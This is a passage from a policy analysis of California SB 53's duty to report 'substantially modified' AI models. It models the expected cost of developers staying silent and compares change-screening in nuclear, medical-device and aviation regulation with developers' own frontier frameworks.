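If the court's line could fall anywhere from 40 to 60, each point the developer raises its cut-off above 40 adds five percentage points to the chance of a fine. That is $50,000 in expected fines to save $15,000, so the developer stays at 40. If the line could fall anywhere from 0 to 100, each point adds only one percentage point, or $10,000. The developer therefore raises its cut-off to 100, pays the fine, and still comes out $500,000 ahead. The court's line averages 50 in all three cases, but the developer over-reports when the range is 40 to 60 and reports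 nothing when it is 0 to 100.

Calfee and Craswell considered correcting such errors by adjusting the fine or the official requirement, but acknowledged that it would be hard to know by how much. They also found that risk aversion makes companies more cautious. A company with more than $500 million in revenue has little reason to fear a $1 million fine, but the employee who would take the blame may fear it much more.

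A precise definition would remove only some of the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore distinguished uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them, and argued that legal uncertainty is less of a problem than usually thought. The staff in the silent retraining example could have known exactly what the law required and still misjudged how dangerous the model had become.

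### The expected cost of silence

A developer that is thinking of staying silent can estimate the cost as

chance of detection × chance that a court finds a breach × penalty.

SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of losing in court, its expected cost at that maximum is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000.

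The table varies these assumptions, and all its probabilities are hypothetical. The $10 million penalty was the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The last row assumes computing costs of $500 million and uses a formula from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its penalties went up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

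| Assumption | Detection | Breach | Penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | $1m | $100,000 |
| A court is certain to find a breach | 20% | 100% | $1m | $200,000 |
| Detection is certain | 100% | 50% | $1m | $500,000 |
| Both are certain | 100% | 100% | $1m | $1m |
| Earlier maximum penalty | 20% | 50% | $10m | $1m |
| 10% of computing cost | 20% | 50% | $50m | $5m |

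Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the expected cost, but some can increase more than others. A perfect definition of "substantially modified" could at most raise the chance of a breach finding from 50% to 100%, which adds $100,000. The chance of detection could increase fivefold, and the legislature can set the penalty as high as it likes. If a developer cares only about money and a report would cost it more than $1 million, for example by delaying a release, SB 53's penalty for a single violation would not persuade it to report, even if detection and defeat in court were certain.

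The total could be higher if the silent company also broke its own framework and misled its customers. A court that counted three separate violations could impose up to $3 million.

Economists have traditionally recommended a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If silence causes $10 million of harm on average and the developer has a 10% chance of being punished, this formula gives a penalty of $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum. Craswell (1999) argued in *Deterrence and Damages* that the formula is often wrong and that the best penalty may be lower or, in some systems, higher. But Calfee and Craswell found that the formula is right for a fixed fine when the defendant has only two choices. Deciding whether to publish a particular report is close to a two-way choice, although a developer can also publish a bad report.

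The fine may also be a small part of what a developer loses. Suppose that news of the hidden retraining would cost it $20 million in lost customers, whether or not a court found a breach. The expected cost becomes 0.2 × (0.5 × $1 million + $20 million), or $4.1 million. Doubling the chance of detection would add $4.1 million, while doubling either the fine or the chance of losing in court would add only $100,000, because the loss of customers doesn't depend on a judgment.

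A precise definition could still help indirectly. Employees are more likely to notice and report a violation if they know what counts as one, and customers may be angrier about a clear breach than about a disputed reading of "substantially". But a company could not be found in breach for failing to report a dangerous change that the definition doesn't cover.

### When companies report too much

The same calculation can produce needless reports. A developer that wants to minimise its costs will report a change whenever the chance that a court would call silence a breach is greater than

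cost of reporting / (chance of detection × penalty).

With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty for failing to make a required report is $200,000. If a report is a short notice that costs $5,000, the developer will send one whenever it sees more than a 2.5% chance that not reporting would be a breach. If a report needs a risk assessment that costs $150,000, the developer will report only when that chance exceeds 75%. One vague phrase could therefore lead developers to send many short notices about trivial updates but not report doubtful changes that need a risk assessment.

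Needless reports are also bad for the public. If only one notice in 50 matters, officials may skim them all and miss the one that does. The developer also takes a risk with everything it publishes, because a report can be misleading. But SB 53's good-faith exception should protect most honest reports.

Raising the penalty increases over-reporting. With a $10 million maximum, the developer would send a $5,000 notice if it saw more than a 0.25% chance of a breach, and would pay for the $150,000 assessment if the chance exceeded 7.5%. This would deter many failures to report, but also produce many assessments of harmless changes. A precise trigger can reduce this problem, though the expected-cost table does not show it. If developers know that the chance of a breach finding is close to either zero or 100%, a legislature can raise the fine without pushing them to report everything.

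### Braithwaite's argument for binding principles

Precise rules can make the law less predictable in complex fields that keep changing, according to a theory of legal certainty by John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation. He developed the theory in *Rules and principles* (2002) and applied it to tax in *Making tax law more certain* (2003). He accepted that rules make the law certain in simple and stable fields. In complex, changing ones, well-advised companies can look for transactions that no rule quite covers. The authorities add a rule to close each gap, the new rules overlap with the old ones, and after some years the result may be harder to predict than if the law had only stated its aim.

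Braithwaite proposed making overarching principles binding in tax law, with specific rules beneath them. The rules only help people apply the principles, and if the two conflict, the principle overrides the rule. An AI law on this model might require developers to report any change that they should expect to raise catastrophic risk materially, and then list examples such as new permissions or a ten-point gain on a security test. A developer that designed an update to avoid every example would still have to report it if it raised the risk enough. However, developers could then be punished even if they had followed the specific rules, which raises the problem of fair notice.

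Nursing homes provide some evidence that principles can work. Australia told homes to offer a "homelike environment" and respect residents' privacy and dignity, instead of setting precise requirements such as a minimum of 80 square feet per resident. The homes improved measurably, according to the Star Tribune's review of a book by Philip Howard, an American lawyer who campaigns for this kind of regulation. Research on nursing-home regulation also found that precise rules did not necessarily lead to more consistent judgements than vague principles. Trying to make one part of the law more reliable could make the whole less reliable. One plausible reason is that inspectors cannot check hundreds of exact rules, so different inspectors check different ones.

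These findings apply only partly to AI companies. A nursing-home inspector can look at the bedrooms, talk to the residents and compare one home with many others. Nobody inspects an AI developer under SB 53, and there are very few developers to compare. The law firm Gowling WLG pointed out that principles work best where practitioners share an understanding of good conduct, as English solicitors mostly do. It doubted that people in AI share enough of one to apply principles consistently, but thought principles might still be "the least worst option available".

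AI is complex and changeable enough for Braithwaite's argument to apply. But "substantially modified" is a poor example of the kind of principle he had in mind, because it doesn't state an aim. A developer can't tell from the phrase whether to measure the change in the weights, in the model's abilities or in the risk. SB 53 also lacks the specific rules that would help developers apply the principle.

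### Black's paradoxes and the conditions for trust

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, tried a principles-based approach on a much larger scale. It promised in 2007 to rely more on principles. By the time Black (2008) studied the FSA in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the credit crisis had begun and the bank Northern Rock had failed. A parliamentary committee accused the FSA of a "substantial failure of regulation". The committee was criticizing how the FSA ran its risk-based supervision, so the failure doesn't clearly count against principles.

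The FSA never gave up detailed rules either, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that regulators rarely use only goals or only rules, and often combine broad goals with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours" (practices they agree in advance to accept).

Black identified seven paradoxes in which principles can produce both the benefit supporters expect and its opposite. The right-hand column applies them to AI reporting with hypothetical examples.

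| Paradox | Black's description | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Principles make a law's aims clearer to some people but harder for others, especially lawyers, to interpret | Engineers recognise a substantial change that the company's lawyers cannot define |
| Communication | Stating a purpose can help people communicate, but principles can also get in the way | The developer thinks "substantial" refers to the amount of training and the state thinks it refers to risk |
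| Compliance | Firms have room to innovate but behave conservatively because they don't know what enforcers will accept | Developers report trivial updates |
| Enforcement | Regulators have flexibility but can become conservative too, especially without political support | The Attorney General sues only over blatant silence |
| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence but may have too much to do | A small safety team has to judge every update |
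| Ethics | Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also require firms to treat compliance as a matter of risk, which can stunt it | Managers compare the likely fine with the cost of a report |
| Trust | Principles can build trust but don't work unless some trust already exists | Developers hide their doubts from officials who might sue them |

Black acknowledged that most of these problems can also arise under detailed rules. The institutions around the principles determine the outcome. For the full version of the approach to work, the regulator and the companies must engage closely and trust each other. Companies must want to do more than the minimum, the regulator must communicate its goals clearly, and enforcement must be predictable. Black added that a culture of litigation, a particular concern in the United States, must be restrained.

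California meets few of these conditions, because its Office of Emergency Services cannot clarify the change triggers by regulation and only a court can impose a penalty. The FSA had extensive enforcement powers of its own, and the courts played a minimal role. Black would call SB 53 "formal" principles-based regulation, because the principles are in the text but the working relationship is missing. The EU comes closer, because companies that have signed the Code of Practice send their Model Reports to the AI Office and can learn what it accepts. But the EU's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to call its enforcement predictable.

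### Principles now and rules later

Before the first of these reporting duties took effect, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to avoid choosing permanently between vague and precise duties. It recommended that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, with a few specific rules where these were already possible. Regulators and third parties would supervise developers closely while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The law would probably become more rule-based over time.

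The break-even calculation supports starting with a principle and writing a precise rule later. A rule written now might last only a year, but early cases under a principle would show officials which changes matter, so a later rule should be easier to write and last longer. This only works if officials see the early cases, and they learn nothing when a developer privately decides that its update isn't safety-relevant.

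Schuett and colleagues named seven assumptions behind their advice and accepted that anyone who disputes them might prefer a more rules-heavy approach. The assumptions have held up unevenly:

- **Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.** This still looks right. OpenAI did not foresee the effect of its own GPT-4o update.
- **Many safety practices are new.** This is less true than it was. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe published safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" among the major developers, while complaining that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Legislators could already turn some of these practices into rules.
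- **Developers are best placed to improve safety practices.** They have the models and most of the relevant staff, so this is plausible for tests and safeguards. It is a weaker reason to let them decide what the public should hear.
- **Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.** The expected-cost calculation supports this. With a $100,000 expected penalty and a report that costs more, silence pays unless the developer fears for its reputation or cares about the duty itself.
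- **Regulators have limited expertise and information.** SB 53 does little to change this for model updates, since developers don't have to send the state their reasons for staying silent.
- **Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.** This is the least certain of the seven for reporting duties. It may be true when officials can examine the evidence, but they can't assess a decision that they never hear about.
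- **Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.** The large ones can afford the lawyers. A smaller frontier developer may find it harder, but SB 53 doesn't expose it to civil penalties.

The proposal depends on close supervision because of the fourth assumption. If developers have an incentive to stay silent, a principle they apply to themselves gives the public little protection. California adopted the principles without much supervision. To replace "substantially modified" with a rule later, its legislature would have to amend the Act. New York's office could write such a rule itself, starting with the changes that developers report there in 2027.

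## How nuclear, medical device and aviation rules screen changes

American regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft have worked for decades with triggers about as vague as "substantially modified". In all three fields, the company first decides whether a change is big enough to involve the regulator. But nuclear operators and device makers must also write down their reasons, which inspectors can read later.

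Crossing the threshold has heavier consequences in these fields than under the AI laws. The company usually has to wait for the regulator's permission, whereas SB 53 lets a developer release a substantially modified model as soon as it publishes a report. Under both kinds of rules, someone inside the company has to make a similar judgement about whether a change matters enough for safety.

### How a nuclear operator screens a change

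A nuclear plant's licence is based on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses how it would respond to a list of possible accidents. Operators often modify their plants, and section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) determines which modifications need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

A nuclear plant operator first checks whether a modification would alter the operating limits in its licence. If it would, the operator needs approval, however small the effect. Otherwise, the operator screens the modification to see whether it is a "change" under Section 50.59, meaning that it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced this definition,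 gives the example of a pump's bearings. The safety report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump has to do, so an operator that replaces them must check whether the new ones affect the pump's performance.

A modification that passes through the screen needs a fuller evaluation against eight criteria. The operator must obtain a licence amendment if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report covers;
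- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make a different type of accident possible;
- make a malfunction with a different result possible;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
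- depart from a method of evaluation that the safety report relies on.

The last criterion makes it harder for an operator to remove a risk from its safety analysis just by recalculating it. The NRC worried that an operator could revise its analysis and update the safety report, and that a later modification would then no longer need approval. An AI developer could do something similar by replacing a security test on which its new model scores badly.

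If none of the criteria applies, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why none applies. It keeps records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants can ask for the full documents.

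Operators must evaluate in writing modifications that meet the definition of a change. When an operator screens out a modification before that step, the record of that decision depends more on industry guidance and the operator's own procedures.

### What went wrong under the old nuclear wording

Before the 1999 revision of 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant operator needed the NRC's approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", or if the change reduced a "margin of safety", a term the regulation did not define. Almost any modification *may* increase some probability slightly. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), the NRC's staff took the strict view that even uncertainty about an increase required approval.

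Many operators based their procedures on a more relaxed industry guide from 1989. In some cases, it let them proceed without approval even though the calculated radiation dose from an accident had risen above the figure in the safety report. The NRC thought the guide was generally sound but never endorsed it, and Thompson warned that operators who followed it on radiation doses could face enforcement. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), the proposal that led to the revision, acknowledged that these different readings had contributed to disputed inspection and enforcement findings.

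The NRC had begun re-examining section 50.59 because of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut. NRC correspondence from the time records a complaint that the operator had removed the full core during refuelling instead of a third of it. The plant's safety analysis did not cover the operator's refuelling method. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected internally before taking the matter to the NRC. When the NRC reviewed other plants, it found that nine sites with 15 reactors also had to change their practices or their licensing documents.

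Section 50.59 already required written evaluations, but this record-keeping duty did not prevent the problem at Millstone. An operator can only evaluate a change it recognises as one, and the NRC had not made sure that safety reports stayed up to date.

The revised wording requires approval only for "more than a minimal increase". A NRC (1999) staff paper records the Commission's instruction that "minimal" should mean more than negligible. Some operators complained that this was still too vague and asked for numbers. For accident frequency, the NRC kept a qualitative test, under which an increase counts only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. For radiation doses, it gave a formula. If an accident would currently expose somebody to a dose *D* and the legal limit is *L*, a change may add no more than

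0.1 × (*L* − *D*).

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline where the NRC has set one for that type of accident. The table shows three of the NRC's worked examples, with doses in rem, an older unit of radiation dose.

| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Legal limit | Largest increase allowed | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-handling accident | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | No |
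| Fuel-handling accident | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, dose to control-room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The second change needs approval even though it ends at a lower dose than the first, because it uses more of the remaining margin in a single step.

The NRC's advisory committee objected that the 10% figure lacked "sufficient justification", according to an NRC record of its comments, and asked how to manage incremental changes. Operators measure each change against the current plant, so ten changes of the maximum size would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original margin. The operator would never reach the legal limit this way, but it could use up almost two-thirds of the margin without seeking approval, unless a lower guideline stopped it.

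The NRC also delayed the new wording until 90 days after it published guidance. That guidance, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), came out in November 2000. In the meantime, the NRC promised not to cite operators for breaking the old wording if the new wording would allow what they did. It also set up an enforcement panel to keep decisions consistent. SB 53 took effect without a comparable guide and does not require any agency to write one.

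The NRC's newer framework for advanced reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also uses the phrase "more than a minimal increase". But the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal, would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is minimal. It would also relax the eighth criterion by letting operators with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models change some evaluation methods without approval. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gave 31 August as the deadline for comments. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change to become final under the same presidential order.

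Regulators can miss a bad judgement even with clearer wording and inspectors on site. Southern California Edison used section 50.59 to install redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant without asking the NRC to approve the new design as a whole. The generators' tubes wore out much faster than expected, one leaked in January 2012, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation.

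### Medical devices and the note to file

Most medium-risk medical devices reach the American market through a "510(k)", a submission showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the device's intended use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) and current FDA guidance both use this wording and give examples such as a significant change in design, material or energy source.

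The FDA has found it hard to define the trigger more exactly. In an early guide, it admitted that staff had been trying to do so almost since Congress passed the device law in 1976. The agency wrote flowcharts with separate branches for changes to labels, technology and materials, and in 2017 it issued a guide specifically for software, but it never replaced "significantly" with a number.

Suppose a hypothetical device reads chest scans and moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list. The manufacturer retrains the software on images from a new type of scanner, and its sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%. The FDA guidance on software changes would take the manufacturer through roughly these questions:

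1. Does the update only strengthen cybersecurity? It does not, so the manufacturer continues.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? The old software was working as specified, so again the answer is no.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control? The new version might miss collapsed lungs in children that the old one caught. If tests can't rule this out, the manufacturer should submit a 510(k).
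4. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? A new warning not to use the software on children could count, and would also point towards a 510(k).
5. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical performance in its intended use? The rise in sensitivity probably does, so the manufacturer should submit a 510(k) even if the earlier answers were reassuring.

The flowchart can therefore require a submission for an improvement. If the manufacturer had only repaired a bug that stopped alerts from reaching radiologists, the second question would have ended the process without a submission. Deciding what is "significant" still takes judgement at several points, but an inspector can see which question the manufacturer answered wrongly.

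When a manufacturer decides not to submit, it documents the decision in its own records, often in a "letter to file" or "note to file". The FDA does not receive the note, but its inspectors can read it when they visit. If they disagree with the decision, the law treats the company as selling the altered device without clearance. The FDA can send a warning letter and, if necessary, ask a court to stop sales.

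In May 2023, the FDA sent such a letter to iRhythm, which makes a wearable heart monitor called the Zio AT, after inspecting the company. Among other things, the FDA objected that iRhythm was promoting the monitor for high-risk patients without clearance for that use. iRhythm later submitted 510(k)s for earlier design changes it had handled through letters to file. The inspection led to a correction, but patients had already been using the changed device.

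Olympus also decided for itself that its redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument for examining the bile ducts, did not need a new 510(k). It began selling the new model in 2010, and the FDA did not ask for a submission until 2014. Hospitals had meanwhile linked duodenoscopes, including this model, to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. Recording such a decision in a company file may do little good if nobody reviews it for years.

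The FDA handles a series of small changes better than the NRC does. Manufacturers must compare each new version with the device the FDA most recently cleared, rather than with the previous version. According to the FDA, they need a new 510(k) when "the sum of the incremental changes" crosses the threshold. An AI law with the same baseline would catch a developer that improved a dangerous capability in five small steps.

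### Approving changes in advance

Frequent retraining would be slow if every update needed its own 510(k). Congress therefore expressly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) explains that a change consistent with the approved plan needs no new submission.

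In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA described these three parts in its 2024 draft guidance for devices generally, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, and kept them in its final guidance for AI-enabled devices that December. For the chest-scan software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if sensitivity stays above 90% for both adults and children on a set of images never used for training. If sensitivity for children fell to 85%, the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan.

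The FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, so the agency can reject one that covers too much. Without that review, a broad plan could become a loophole, like a broad first assessment under the EU AI Act.

For a frontier model, a plan of this kind could cover routine changes such as new languages or corrections to the system prompt. Writing one for general improvements in reasoning would be much harder, because neither the developer nor the regulator could list the new abilities in advance. The silent retraining on computer-security problems is an intermediate case, because a developer could agree in advance on the tests and a maximum score, but the plan would cover only the dangers that the tests measure.

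### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers need approval for a "type design", the specification that every aircraft of that model must match. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Other changes are major, apart from a few special categories.

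A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document on design changes states that the manufacturer, as certificate holder, must decide whether its own change is major or minor. For a major change, it must submit data to the FAA to support approval. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it can make a minor change under a method acceptable to the FAA before submitting any such data.

The regulation is less clear about what the manufacturer must write down. When the FAA drafted guidance in 2009, MARPA, which represents makers of replacement parts, argued in *New proposed standards for distinguishing major minor changes in type design* (2009) that the regulation did not require anyone to classify a change. ASA (2009), a trade association for aviation suppliers, asked the FAA to delete the chapter on recordkeeping because the White House budget office had not cleared it. Both groups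 had an interest in less paperwork, but they had noticed a real gap in the regulation, since a company can follow the distinction between major and minor changes without leaving a clear record of how it applied it.

The FAA also authorises some employees of large manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. This gives the agency more expertise than it could afford to hire, but the manufacturers still pay these employees.

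Both arrangements contributed to the failed oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after faulty readings from a single sensor on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

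The MAX went through a full certification process as a new version of the 737, not as a minor change. But within that project, Boeing understated the significance of one function, and later of a revision to it.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore did not focus on it. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power to move the aircraft's tail surface, but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

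According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing staff noted at a 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. So they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate Boeing's MCAS software as a complete, integrated function. The FAA had received many documents about the aircraft, but the information on MCAS was fragmented, and nobody had to compare the final version with Boeing's first description. A duty to keep records would not have been enough, because the FAA needed a single document that Boeing had to reopen when it gave the software more power.

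In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and prosecutors later dropped the charge against Boeing under a further settlement. The charge concerned deception, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Boeing had misapplied a phrase like "appreciable effect".

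In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. According to the FAA document, the law lists what this covers, including the safety assessment of any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. So Congress dealt with one vague judgement, what counts as safety-critical, by naming documents that the manufacturer must hand over.

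### What AI regulators lack

The table compares the three regimes with SB 53's duty to report on a substantially modified model.

| | Nuclear | Medical devices | Aviation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "More than a minimal increase" and four other kinds of effect | "Could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness | More than "no appreciable effect" | "Substantially modified" |
| Who decides first | Operator | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Developer |
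| Record of a decision that no approval or report is due | Written evaluation, plus a summary to the NRC | Note in the manufacturer's files | No express duty in the definition | None required |
| Who can check it | Inspectors stationed at the plant | Visiting inspectors | FAA staff and authorised company employees | Nobody routinely |
| Official examples or flowcharts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval before a significant change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

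California has none of these tools. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to write examples and perhaps to require records. Illinois will have yearly audits from 2028, although the developer's relationship with its auditor may affect how critical the audits are. The European AI Office comes closest to the older regulators. It receives signatories' Model Reports, and it can evaluate models and restrict their sale. Developers don't need approval from any of these authorities before releasing a modified model, and none of the authorities has inspectors at a developer's offices.

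A screening record would be the easiest tool to add. In the silent retraining example, the developer would have to write a page or two before release, stating what it changed, which earlier version it compared the new one with, what tests it ran, and why it thought no report was due. A named employee would sign it.

This would make enforcement easier even if "substantially modified" stayed undefined. If the developer had no record, the state could prove that violation without arguing about what the phrase means. If the record left out a security test on which the model's score had jumped, investigators would have evidence that the developer had not made an honest mistake. If the record was complete and sensible but turned out to be wrong, the developer would have a good argument for a small penalty.

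The record would also raise the expected cost of not reporting if the law made a missing record a separate violation. Without that violation, the expected cost is $100,000 under the earlier starting assumptions, which include a 20% chance of detection. If officials were certain to win in court over a missing record, the expected cost of having neither a report nor a record would rise by 0.2 × $1 million, to $300,000. If officials also asked every large developer for its records once a year, they would almost certainly notice a missing one, and that violation alone would have an expected cost of about $1 million.

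A developer could respond by writing the same empty paragraph for every update. The NRC's summaries and the FDA's inspections make this riskier, but officials read only some of the records, sometimes years late, as San Onofre and Olympus show. The law would also need its own screen to keep the number of records manageable. It could follow the nuclear definition and require a record only when a change affects a dangerous capability, a safeguard, the model's permissions, or an evaluation the developer relies on to show that the model is safe. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would then not normally need a record, but adding an instruction to ignore certain sources might.

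### Stable designs and long failure records

Engineers understand reactors, medical devices and aircraft far better than anyone understands a frontier model. They can say what each part is for, and they often have years of data on how it fails. An AI developer cannot identify the "design function" of most of a model's weights, so it may not know which changes affect a design function.

This objection applies most strongly to the numerical tests. The NRC's 10% formula needs a legal limit and a trusted way to calculate the radiation dose, and catastrophic AI risk has no equivalent of either. A developer could invent both, but the resulting number would be unreliable despite its precision.

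The argument is weaker against the rest of the nuclear process. The NRC acknowledged that when it originally licensed plants, it generally assumed that equipment would fail and did not estimate how likely this was. Severe reactor accidents are also too rare to provide much failure data. The NRC expected operators to answer most of the "minimal increase" questions qualitatively, using engineering judgement and a written description of the plant.

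The designs are not always stable either. In June 2026, the NRC issued a new guide to evaluating changes because the criteria in section 50.59 may not readily apply to plants whose licences rely more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026). The FDA already applies its change rules to AI software that manufacturers retrain, though these devices, unlike frontier models, have a defined medical use.

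One commenter on the NRC's 1998 proposal asked the agency to give US gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium, the same new flexibility as reactors. The NRC refused because the plants had much less design information, and controlling changes successfully depends on how well the operator understands what it is changing. By the same reasoning, poor understanding of AI models is an argument for giving developers less discretion not to report changes.

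The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle to copying these regimes directly. Waiting up to 24 months for a summary may be acceptable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer may release several major model updates in a year. Large developers could instead add a list of their screening decisions to the summaries of internal-use risk that they must already send California, every three months by default.

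## Developers' own documents as the reporting trigger

Nuclear operators and device makers screen their changes against criteria that a regulator wrote, but in California each large AI developer writes its own. The California Legislature requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report, and the company must follow its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to report any update that raises its score on a security test by at least ten points. If it releases an update with a 12-point gain without publishing a report, it has broken the law, even though the legislature never mentioned test scores.

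Using developers' own documents as the trigger leaves the definition of a safety-relevant change to people who know the models, but SB 53 sets almost no minimum for what they write. Section 22757.12 lists ten topics, and the developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. A company that writes "our safety team decides case by case" has arguably met that requirement. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments turned the bill's "safety and security protocols" into frameworks that only large developers need, so smaller companies don't have to define a safety-relevant change at all.

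SB 53 also leaves open whether the developer's own test for "substantially modified" is final. Suppose a framework sets an absurdly high bar and a retrained model stays just below it. The developer would argue that the legislature let it define the phrase. The state would answer that the duty to publish uses the phrase without mentioning the framework, and that the phrase also applies to companies that have no framework. The state's reading fits the text better, but a court that accepted it would have to define the phrase itself.

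### How the frameworks treat a changed model

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties. The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code of Practice. It contains no test for when a model is substantially modified. The nearest provision concerns updates to Model Reports, which OpenAI treats as the same thing as California's transparency reports. OpenAI promises to update a report if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the model's risks, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It also says that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

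California could argue that leaving out the test is a violation in itself. That would be easier to prove than a case about a particular model, because nobody would have to decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI could reply that the European provision covers most of the same models in practice, but it would then be relying on a promise it expressly limited to Europe.

Google's test is more substantive. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment when the company first deploys a new frontier model externally. Under a separate provision for later versions, Google commits to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project's account of several disputes.

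One of those disputes is the closest real case so far to the silent retraining. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, its specialised reasoning mode, which the *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement called "a major upgrade". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

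That inference is plausible but unproven. In any case, a gain of 53 percentage points is hard to call anything but a material increase in performance, although ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous skills. Google may well have done the evaluations it promised, but outsiders had no new published assessment to check, and Google first said that none was necessary.

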